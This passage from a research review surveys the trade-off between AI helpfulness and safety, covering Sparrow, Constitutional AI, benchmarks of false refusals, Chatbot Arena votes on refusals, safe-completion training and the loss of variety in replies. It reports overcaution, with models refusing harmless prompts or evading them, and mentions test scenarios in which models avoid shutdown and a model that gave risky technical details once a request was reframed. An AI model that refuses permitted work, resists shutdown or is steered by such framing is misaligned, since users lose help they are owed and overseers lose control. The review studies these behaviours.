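The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also shrank as models grew, at least in reward models. When Bai and colleagues made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percentage points in the smallest reward model and by only 1.5 in the largest. Larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from innocent ones. But this result shows only that larger reward models predict both kinds of preference well, not that a large dialogue model gives up less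 helpfulness to become safe.

### Sparrow and separate rules

DeepMind tried to reduce the conflict by splitting "harmless" into specific rules. Its chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, had 23 rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings or opinions. Raters picked the best of several replies in some chats, and in others they tried to make the model break one assigned rule. The team trained one reward model on the preferences and another to estimate how likely it was that Sparrow had broken a given rule.

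Sparrow was trained from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter pre-trained model, and compared with a baseline of Chinchilla given a prompt showing a well-behaved assistant. People preferred Sparrow's replies more often than the baseline's, and when they tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time, much less often than with the baseline. However, Sparrow was no better at avoiding stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice, for which the team had collected less data.

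The full system differed from the baseline in several ways, but the team also compared simpler versions, without search, that differed only in their rewards and training conversations. Training on preferences alone made people choose the model's replies much more often, but the model also broke the rules more often. Rewarding the model for following rules reduced violations, and so did training it on conversations in which someone tried to provoke it. The version with both had the fewest violations, and people still clearly preferred it to the baseline. Safety training therefore did not cancel the gain from preference training, although the researchers saw a tension between the two.

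Sparrow also chose among eight candidate replies before answering. It scored each one by

$$\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p} + e^{\bar{p}}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where *p* is the candidate's preference score, *p̄* is the average preference score, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule *i*. The first factor is close to 1 for a very good reply and close to 0 for a very poor one.

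Sparrow could trade some safety for quality, whereas LaMDA discarded any candidate below a safety threshold. For example, a lively reply might score 0.8 on the first factor and certainly follow 22 of the 23 rules, but have a 90% chance of breaking the last one. Its second factor is 0.1<sup>1/23</sup>, or about 0.90, so its total is 0.72. It would rank above a refusal that follows every rule but scores 0.3 on the first factor, for a total of 0.30. This method protects a chatbot from becoming evasive, but it may let through replies that clearly break a single rule.

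The preference results come from Sparrow's answers to 200 opening messages, mostly factual questions. The team excluded small talk because success is harder to define there. The rule against claiming feelings or opinions would probably matter most in small talk, where earlier chatbots had relied on an invented personality, but nobody measured whether the rule made Sparrow less engaging.

### Constitutional AI and evasive replies

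Anthropic next changed which safe replies the reward model scores highest. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. The paper attributes this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful messages.

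The new assistant was meant to refuse harmful requests but always engage with the user and explain its objections. This reversed the view of safety in the BlenderBot experiments, where changing the subject was the desired behaviour. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that avoiding a topic might be good in some contexts, but considered it a fault in an assistant because it makes the model less transparent and less helpful.

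"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) describes giving provocative prompts to a model trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its reply according to a written principle and rewrite it. The revised reply said that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. After several rounds of this for each prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revised replies.

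That model then wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a principle from the same list of roughly ten, which the team called a constitution. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as usual.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in open-ended conversations. At any given level of helpfulness, they rated the constitutional models less harmful than Anthropic's earlier models. This is good evidence that a large part of the earlier conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness came from how Anthropic had collected its data, and that a model can be safe without being evasive.

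The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the team also changed the instructions for raters. When two replies were equally harmless, raters now had to prefer the less evasive one. This favored models that explain themselves and lowered the earlier assistant's harmlessness scores. The change is reasonable if evasion is a fault, but the new scores reflect a different idea of harmlessness from the old ones.

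The ratings also don't show whether people enjoyed hearing the model's objections. A short refusal may be dull, but an explanation of why a request is wrong could feel like a lecture, especially if the user meant no harm. ProsocialDialog, whose model Prost also confronted users about troubling remarks, did not answer this question either.

### Newer measurements

Recent papers usually measure the alignment tax with exam-style tests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's score on a set of general tests after safety training. The definition would work equally well with ratings of conversation, but a drop in one kind of score is little evidence of a drop in the other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that studies measure different aspects of the tax, and recommends measuring safety, people's preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming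 that some loss is unavoidable.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that a safety measure applied before preference training slightly reduced the models' capabilities. They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The baseline had the same training without these documents.

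The safety scenarios offered the models two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The baseline chose the bad action 45% of the time and the new model 9% of the time. On scenarios that the synthetic documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. Much of the difference remained after identical post-training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the bad action 34% of the time and the new model 9%.

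The safety result came with a drop of at most 4 percentage points in the average score on seven ability tests. Both were measured with exam-style tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model became better or worse to talk to. The models are also below the size at which Bai and colleagues saw the loss in ability disappear, so a larger one might lose less.

In August 2026, *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* reported a larger loss from preference training. The experiment started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already had ordinary post-training, and continued training it on the helpfulness preference data that Anthropic published in 2022.

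| Test | Before | Trained on all the data | Trained on a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 |
| School mathematics | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 |
| Programming | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Exams in many subjects | 68.8 | 66.2 | 68.2 |
| Science questions | 83.6 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Average of the five tests | 76.9 | 71.5 | 74.8 |
| Alignment score | 61.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 |

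Training on all the data lowered the average by 5.4 points and raised the alignment score, which here measures helpfulness, by 3.8. Training on a random selection of the data produced most of that gain with less than half the loss. Following precise instructions dropped the most, by almost 10 points, which users would notice if they asked for a reply of a certain length or format.

The model was learning only from choices about helpfulness, so safety training can't have caused this drop. The age of the data may have contributed. Crowdworkers had chosen between replies from Anthropic's 2022 models, and training a much newer model to prefer the better of two old replies could undo some of what Meta had taught it.

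## Refusals and user satisfaction, 2023 to 2026

A model trained on many examples of refusing harmful requests tends to refuse harmless ones as well. In 2023, two teams measured this by changing the amount of safety data while keeping the rest of the training data the same. Later researchers studied how people react when a model refuses their requests.

### More safety data, more false refusals

In the larger experiment, described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained six versions of its dialogue model Llama 2-Chat. All six used the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, but the number of safety examples ranged from none to about 100,000. Meta's reward models then scored each version's replies for safety and helpfulness. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. Meta suggested that the large amount of helpfulness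 data had prevented a decline in helpfulness.

The average could easily have stayed steady despite some false refusals. Even when trained on all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. False refusals became more common on both sets of prompts as the amount of safety data grew.

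Meta also saw replies get worse without becoming refusals. In one step, the team had the model answer provocative prompts with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, then fine-tuned it on the prompts and answers with that instruction removed. If the model's original reply was good, the new one was often vaguer and full of generic concerns. Meta therefore kept the new reply only when its safety reward model scored that reply higher than the original.

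In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used smaller models and much less data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 general instructions and up to 2,000 safety examples, most of which paired a harmful request with a refusal written by GPT-3.5. They trained a baseline model on the same general instructions without the safety examples. The researchers read the baseline's first 50 replies to malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, about 2% to 5% of the training data, made the replies much less harmful.

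Safety fine-tuning did not meaningfully lower scores on standard tests. A model trained with 2,000 safety examples scored 77.1% on a test of yes-or-no questions, compared with 77.2% for the baseline. On 300 AlpacaEval instructions, ChatGPT rated the safer model's answers above those of an older OpenAI model 33.0% of the time, and the baseline's answers 30.2% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

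Bianchi and colleagues found that the model fine-tuned with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo. Two of the researchers compared replies to these questions without knowing which model had written them, and often preferred the baseline model's. The team suspected that the safety data contained too few harmless requests that looked harmful.

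The wording of the refusals used in training may matter more than their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on safety examples that contained a statement of refusal, the reason for refusing, or both. The table shows how often each version complied with the safe prompts in XSTest, a test for false refusals.

| Safety examples | Refusal statement only | Reason only | Both |
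|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |

Training on 2,048 bare refusals reduced compliance to 16%. Models trained only on reasons stayed above 70% and were nearly as safe, complying with 1% to 6% of harmful prompts. Adding a reason to a refusal statement did not help much, so the statement itself seems to cause the drop. Perhaps a model can learn to produce a fixed opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" without learning what makes a request harmful, whereas a reason has to fit the request.

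### How tests detect false refusals

False refusals are rare in ordinary use, so researchers test for them with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such prompts, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some describe violence in a video game, and others ask for private facts about fictional characters.

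The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. The unsafe prompts differ from the safe ones by only a few words, such as a question about killing a person instead of a Python process. People label each reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. In a partial refusal, the model might object to killing time at an airport and then suggest ways to pass the time there.

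| Model | Full refusals of safe prompts | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Llama 2 refused half as often after its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, was removed. Its weights had not changed, so training was responsible for only some of the refusals. Even without the system prompt, the model refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers, on the grounds that discussing ways to beat someone was not appropriate. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models overreact to particular words. Mistral 7B answered nearly every safe prompt but also complied with some of the most unsafe ones.

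A set of 250 handwritten prompts is small, and it was soon too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing in *OR-Bench*. They used Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, to generate 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then to rewrite each one as five prompts that look harmful but are safe. They kept the rewritten prompts that a majority of three other language models classified as safe, as well as any that the majority rejected but Mistral 7B answered harmlessly.

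This produced 80,000 prompts. The team also selected about 1,000 hard prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and added 600 toxic prompts that a model should refuse. Among 32 models, those that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard but safe prompts. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude models were the safest and had the most false refusals, while Mistral models accepted most prompts of both kinds.

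The correlation is across released models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't prove that safety training caused the false refusals. Some of the refusals may also have been correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, are actually toxic. Models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts, so these may make up a much larger share of the hard set.

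### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

None of these tests measure how much a refusal bothers the user, but votes on Chatbot Arena give some idea. Users of this website type a prompt, see replies from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from the site.

Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy. In an ethical refusal, the model declines a request for reasons such as safety, law or morality. In a technical refusal, it cites a limitation such as having no access to live data. In a disclaimer, it mentions one of these concerns but still tries to answer.

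| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

People chose ethical refusals less than a quarter as often as normal replies. Against normal replies, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. Technical refusals are similar to abstention, which people also rated poorly in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Ethical disclaimers did well overall partly because some were compared with refusals. They won 27% of the time against normal replies.

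The penalty for refusing was smaller when the request was clearly harmful. An automatic moderation system from OpenAI flagged 30% of the prompts that had led to ethical refusals. Refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. On requests for help with illegal activity, refusals still lost more than twice as often as they won (34% to 15%).

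Longer refusals also did better. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 8%. Most refusals are short, however, so one standard deviation may be more than the usual difference between two of them. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt also did slightly better. Pasch recommends that models avoid stock phrases and give reasons or alternatives, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites several earlier user studies that support this.

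The reason a model gives for refusing may itself offend the user. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an analysis of 3,200 replies, most models justify refusals on ethical grounds in a way that shifts blame onto the user. This might explain why people disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones, though the two types of refusal also respond to different kinds of request.

In Chatbot Arena, as in an experiment, both models reply to the same prompt, so a difficult prompt can't explain why the refusal lost. But nobody assigned refusals or their wording at random. Long refusals may come mostly from better models or in response to more serious requests. Pasch adjusted for which models were involved, but other differences remain. Visitors to the site also choose their own prompts, and some may be testing what a model will say. The votes reflect only what the person asking wanted,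 so someone who asks for help with a crime will probably vote for the model that provides it.

The effect on a model's overall popularity was also small, because ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of replies. If they had all won as often as normal replies, the average win rate across all replies would have risen by less than one percentage point. The effect could be much larger for someone who often asks about medicine, security or other sensitive subjects.

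*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from the same website, by then called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect which models people choose. Proprietary models gave better replies but refused more often than open-source ones, which left room for weaker open-source models to compete on risky prompts. The paper estimates that proprietary models could gain market share if every model had to follow the same moderation policy. This gain is predicted from a statistical model of votes between pairs of replies, since the votes don't record people switching between services.

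### Partial compliance

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on the wording of refusals. Each of 480 participants in the United States received eight requests to a chatbot, with a motive for each. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes, either to fill a coffee-table book or to rework into something offensive. For each request, participants read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on several seven-point scales.

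Each reply was one of five types: full compliance, direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, refusal with a related suggestion, or partial compliance. Partial compliance meant giving general information with no usable details and no mention that anything had been left out.

People liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial compliance came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Refusals with an explanation or an alternative rated between partial compliance and direct refusal. The motive by itself had almost no effect on the ratings, but people in a malicious role reacted more negatively to a refusal than people in an innocent one.

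Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance for requests where the user's intent is unclear, but its advantage may depend on people not noticing what is missing. The participants were playing a role and saw just one reply to each request. They didn't need the information, so they had little reason to notice that a reply was too vague to use. Someone with a real question might waste time on a vague answer when they would have looked elsewhere after a plain refusal. Hiding the refusal also conflicts with the transparency Anthropic wanted when it trained its assistant to explain its objections.

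### AI judges are kinder to refusals

Zheng and colleagues tested nine current models and found that they seldom used partial compliance, and used it less often than other kinds of refusal. Six reward models, one of them GPT-4o acting as a judge, often ranked it lowest of the refusal types. When a request came with a malicious motive, several of them ranked a direct refusal highest. Training a model with these reward models could therefore push it towards the kind of refusal that people like least.

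A second paper on the Chatbot Arena comparisons, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), found a similar mismatch. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of replies that people had voted on. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o, 27% with Llama 3 and 8% with people. Part of this gap arises because the AI judges declared far fewer ties, so the next table leaves out ties and shows how often each type of reply won the remaining comparisons.

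| Type of reply | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The AI judges agreed fairly closely with people about technical refusals but rated ethical ones much more favourably. Pasch attributes this to the judges' safety training, which may have taught them to treat a refusal as responsible behaviour. The judges may sometimes be right, since people who ask for something harmful have a reason to dislike a refusal.

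The finding is a problem for anyone who uses an AI judge to check whether safety training has made a model's replies worse, as Bianchi and colleagues did with AlpacaEval. If the training makes a model refuse more often, the judge's scores may show a smaller loss in quality than users would notice. This bias should make little difference for ordinary instructions that no model refuses.

### Safe completions

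In 2025, OpenAI stopped training its models to choose between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of how the old approach could fail. OpenAI's o3 model specified the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem. When a slightly blunter prompt asked for the same information, o3 replied only that it couldn't help.

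The new method, called safe completion, judges the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and earns the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

A reply can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives and a clear explanation. With some invented scores, four replies to the pyrotechnics question might earn these rewards:

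| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Mostly general, with some risky details | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Full instructions get no reward, however useful they are, and a bare refusal gets very little. If OpenAI added the two scores instead of multiplying them, the full instructions would get 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. When asked the real question, GPT-5 declined to give the figures but suggested professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

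Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that were identical except that one used refusal training and the other used safe-completion training. Human reviewers compared the versions' replies to prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from a random sample of 2,000 ChatGPT prompts. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version in 30%, with the rest tied. They judged 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's.

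This is strong evidence that a model can refuse less bluntly without becoming less safe overall. An automatic grader found slightly more unsafe replies to openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the failures tended to be less severe. On malicious requests, helpfulness scores from the same grader rose by more than one point out of four. Much of that gain comes from the scoring scale, on which a bare refusal earns one point and a refusal with concrete alternatives earns up to three.

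Human reviewers preferred GPT-5 to o3 by a similar margin, 56% to 32%, but those models differ in many other ways. OpenAI had also relaxed its policy, for example by allowing models to describe common methods of car theft in general terms. The reviewers saw only single replies, so they couldn't tell whether a long list of alternatives would become tiresome in a conversation.

### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

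Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this does little to prevent false refusals when a model avoids thinking about the harmful interpretation of a prompt. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, with separate rewards for its reasoning and its answer. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the reasoning for exploring how to do what the user asked, up to a cap, and the answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they rewarded the model for being helpful. The idea is that a model can better tell whether the user means the harmful interpretation if it has thought that interpretation through.

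Each reward had to apply to its own part of the text. When the researchers applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole output, the reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.

Kim and Kumar summarise each model's performance as

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2 + c^2}{2}}$$

where *d* is the share of attacks the model resists and *c* is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it doesn't refuse. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for the safety of its answers to harmful prompts. The formula is a poor measure of balance, though, because a model that refused everything would still score 0.71. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the replies either. In their example of a successful answer to a harmful prompt, the model says only that it is sorry but can't assist, the kind of stock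 refusal that did badly in Chatbot Arena. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method aimed at this problem, which keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive suggestions.

### Refusal rates in newer models

False refusals have become less common in large models. On the full OR-Bench set, Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the safe prompts and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%. Cui and colleagues found that newer models typically refused fewer than their predecessors. By 2024, Llama 3 70B answered nearly all the safe prompts in XSTest. Later versions of GPT-3.5 also became less safe, however, so fewer false refusals don't always mean that a model has become better at telling safe requests from harmful ones.

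Small models have more trouble staying safe without refusing harmless requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to become about as safe, and that its false refusals were harder to keep down. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) gives an example of a harmless XSTest prompt that the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 refused.

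A company's models can also behave differently depending on how people access them. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that chat websites consistently applied stricter moderation than APIs, the interfaces that let other software send prompts directly to a model. OR-Bench tested models through APIs without a system prompt, so its refusal rates may be lower than those on the websites.

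## Fluency, variety and human-likeness after post-training, 2023 to 2026

Training can make a model refuse requests, which is easy to spot, but it could also make the model's ordinary replies clumsier, more alike or less human. Researchers have studied all three possibilities but have rarely isolated the effect of safety training. Only two of the experiments in this section trained models on safety data, and in both, the training also taught the models other things.

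### Fluency in Hausa

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) measured fluency during safety training in Hausa, a West African language with more than 200 million speakers. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had ordinary post-training but wrote poor Hausa. They machine-translated 10,000 English safety examples and had people correct 3,000 of them.

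The team first trained the model to imitate safe replies (supervised fine-tuning). They then trained some versions further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Google's Gemini model judged the replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Every version, including the baseline, scored 100% for safety on the harmful prompts. The table gives the other results, in percent. For language quality, a reply counts fully if Gemini rated it high and half if it rated it medium.

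| Version | False refusals | Helpfulness | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Supervised, 3,000 examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Supervised, then DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, then DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

The baseline's perfect safety score is little evidence of good judgement, because incoherent replies contain nothing dangerous and so counted as safe refusals. Gemini rated 96% of the baseline's replies to harmful prompts low in quality, and many did not engage with the prompt at all.

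Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved the model's Hausa, and DPO then removed nearly all of the improvement. Lemofouet and colleagues suggest that DPO teaches a model to favour one reply over another without rewarding good language. But the DPO versions score almost the same as the baseline on every measure in the table, so DPO may simply have undone most of the earlier training.

The safety examples were also examples of Hausa, which the model badly needed, so the gain from supervised fine-tuning doesn't mean that safety training makes models more fluent in general. The extra Hausa may also explain why more safety data reduced false refusals here, whereas false refusals became more common as Meta added safety data to Llama 2.

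### When judges misread incoherent replies

Other automated judges make the opposite mistake. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics and multiple-choice science, with no safety data. They then asked each model 1,840 harmful questions. Some of the models trained on multiple-choice tests replied with a single letter, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these letters unsafe.

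In the version of Qwen3-8B that did best on the science test, 35.8% of replies were labelled harmful, up from 6.8% before fine-tuning. Much of this increase may be due to a loss of coherence rather than safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a model's safety score alongside the perplexity of its replies, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, an older model. This check would catch stray letters and garbled sentences but would miss dull stock phrases.

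Neither study shows whether safety training makes a model less fluent in a language that it already writes well.

### How preference training narrows the range of replies

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar prompts better than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but gave less varied replies. Researchers call this loss of variety "mode collapse" because the model keeps returning to its most likely replies.

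Preference training doesn't have to reduce variety. If raters like four jokes equally, training with a KL penalty multiplies each joke's original probability by the same factor, so the model should keep telling them in the same proportions as before.

However, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favour familiar text. Suppose the four jokes are equally funny, but the reward includes a bonus of α log π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) for text that the model already considered likely. The best possible model is then

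$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')^{1+\alpha/\beta}}$$

With α = 0.4 and a drift penalty of β = 0.1, training raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling.

| Joke | Before training | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 79% |
| B | 30% | 19% |
| C | 20% | 2% |
| D | 10% | 0.1% |

With these rewards, raters would choose joke A over joke D only about 64% of the time, but the trained model would tell joke A most of the time and almost never tell joke D. A weaker drift penalty would narrow the range of jokes further, although real training often stops well short of the optimum.

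### Measuring variety

To measure variety, researchers usually collect several replies to the same prompt and compare them. One method uses an embedding model, which turns each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The similarity of two lists *u* and *v* is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the embeddings of two replies, cos(*u*, *v*), is close to 1 when the replies mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The average of 1 − cos(*u*, *v*) over all pairs measures the diversity of the replies.

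Another way to measure variety uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. A third counts the different short word sequences in the replies, adjusting for length. These methods can give different results because sentences such as "Time is a river" and "the years flow past like water" share an idea but hardly any words.

If someone has sorted the replies by idea, the effective number of ideas is

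$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of replies expressing idea *i*. Four equally common ideas give 4. In the joke example, the effective number falls from 3.6 before training to 1.8 at the optimum.

### Random numbers, hiding places and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the pre-trained Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, one by Meta and three made with an open recipe called Tulu. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models favoured 7, as people often do, and Meta's version chose it most of the time.

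In a game of hide and seek, each model picked a hiding place, and a program with access to the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A player choosing at random would escape about 85% of the time. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the pre-trained one escaped 76% of the time and Meta's post-trained version 31%. The Tulu version with only supervised fine-tuning escaped 53% of the time, compared with 33% to 35% for the two that also had preference training, so both stages seem to have made the model more predictable. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also reports that the supervised and reward-based stages affect different kinds of variety.

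The test most relevant to conversation was a poetry contest. The pre-trained model and two post-trained ones each wrote five short poems on each of four topics, and people made 720 comparisons between the poems. In separate contests, they judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred.

The pre-trained model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. If the three models were equally likely to win, this would happen about once in 81 times. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it wrote the preferred poem on only one topic. Its poem about coffee ended "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while another model's poem began "Rich aroma fills the air".

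People could therefore recognise originality without liking it. Their preferences were weakly correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and essentially uncorrelated with originality (−0.08). A developer who trains on such preferences will get pleasant poems, which may be what most users want from a single reply. Someone who asks for a poem every day might want something else, but the contest did not test this. West and Potts did not separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of post-training.

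### Similar answers from different models

Switching models may not give users much more variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same prompt was above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of Qwen wrote identical ones.

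Replies to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, are a poor baseline for these figures because any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Their median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

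In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a decoding method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remains after the fairer comparison.

Neither team could say whether people would be more original than the models. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

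Both studies also tested only finished models and didn't compare them with their pre-trained versions, so they can't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training, let alone from safety training.

### Variety after training on safety data

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, came closer to testing safety training. They took a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, applied four kinds of preference training using a mixture of general and safety examples, and compared 16 replies to each test prompt.

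The overall diversity score, an average of three measures like those above, hardly differed between methods. On the embedding measure alone, DPO, KTO (a method similar to DPO) and PPO (the standard reinforcement learning method in RLHF) made replies more alike. ORPO, in which the model continues to imitate example replies during preference training, did not.

ORPO was also the least safe of the four. On one set of harmful prompts that differed from the training data, it gave unsafe answers 42% of the time, compared with 11% for DPO and 58% for the model given only supervised fine-tuning. This looks like a trade-off between safety and variety, but four methods are too few to establish one. The loss of variety could just as easily have come from the general preference data as from the safety data.

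Users can recover some variety by raising the temperature, a decoding setting that makes less likely tokens more common. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased diversity for every method. The extra variety did not make the DPO model less safe, as its share of unsafe answers on the same prompts fell from 12.6% to 11.0%. The main drawback was less concise replies.

### Predicting people's behaviour

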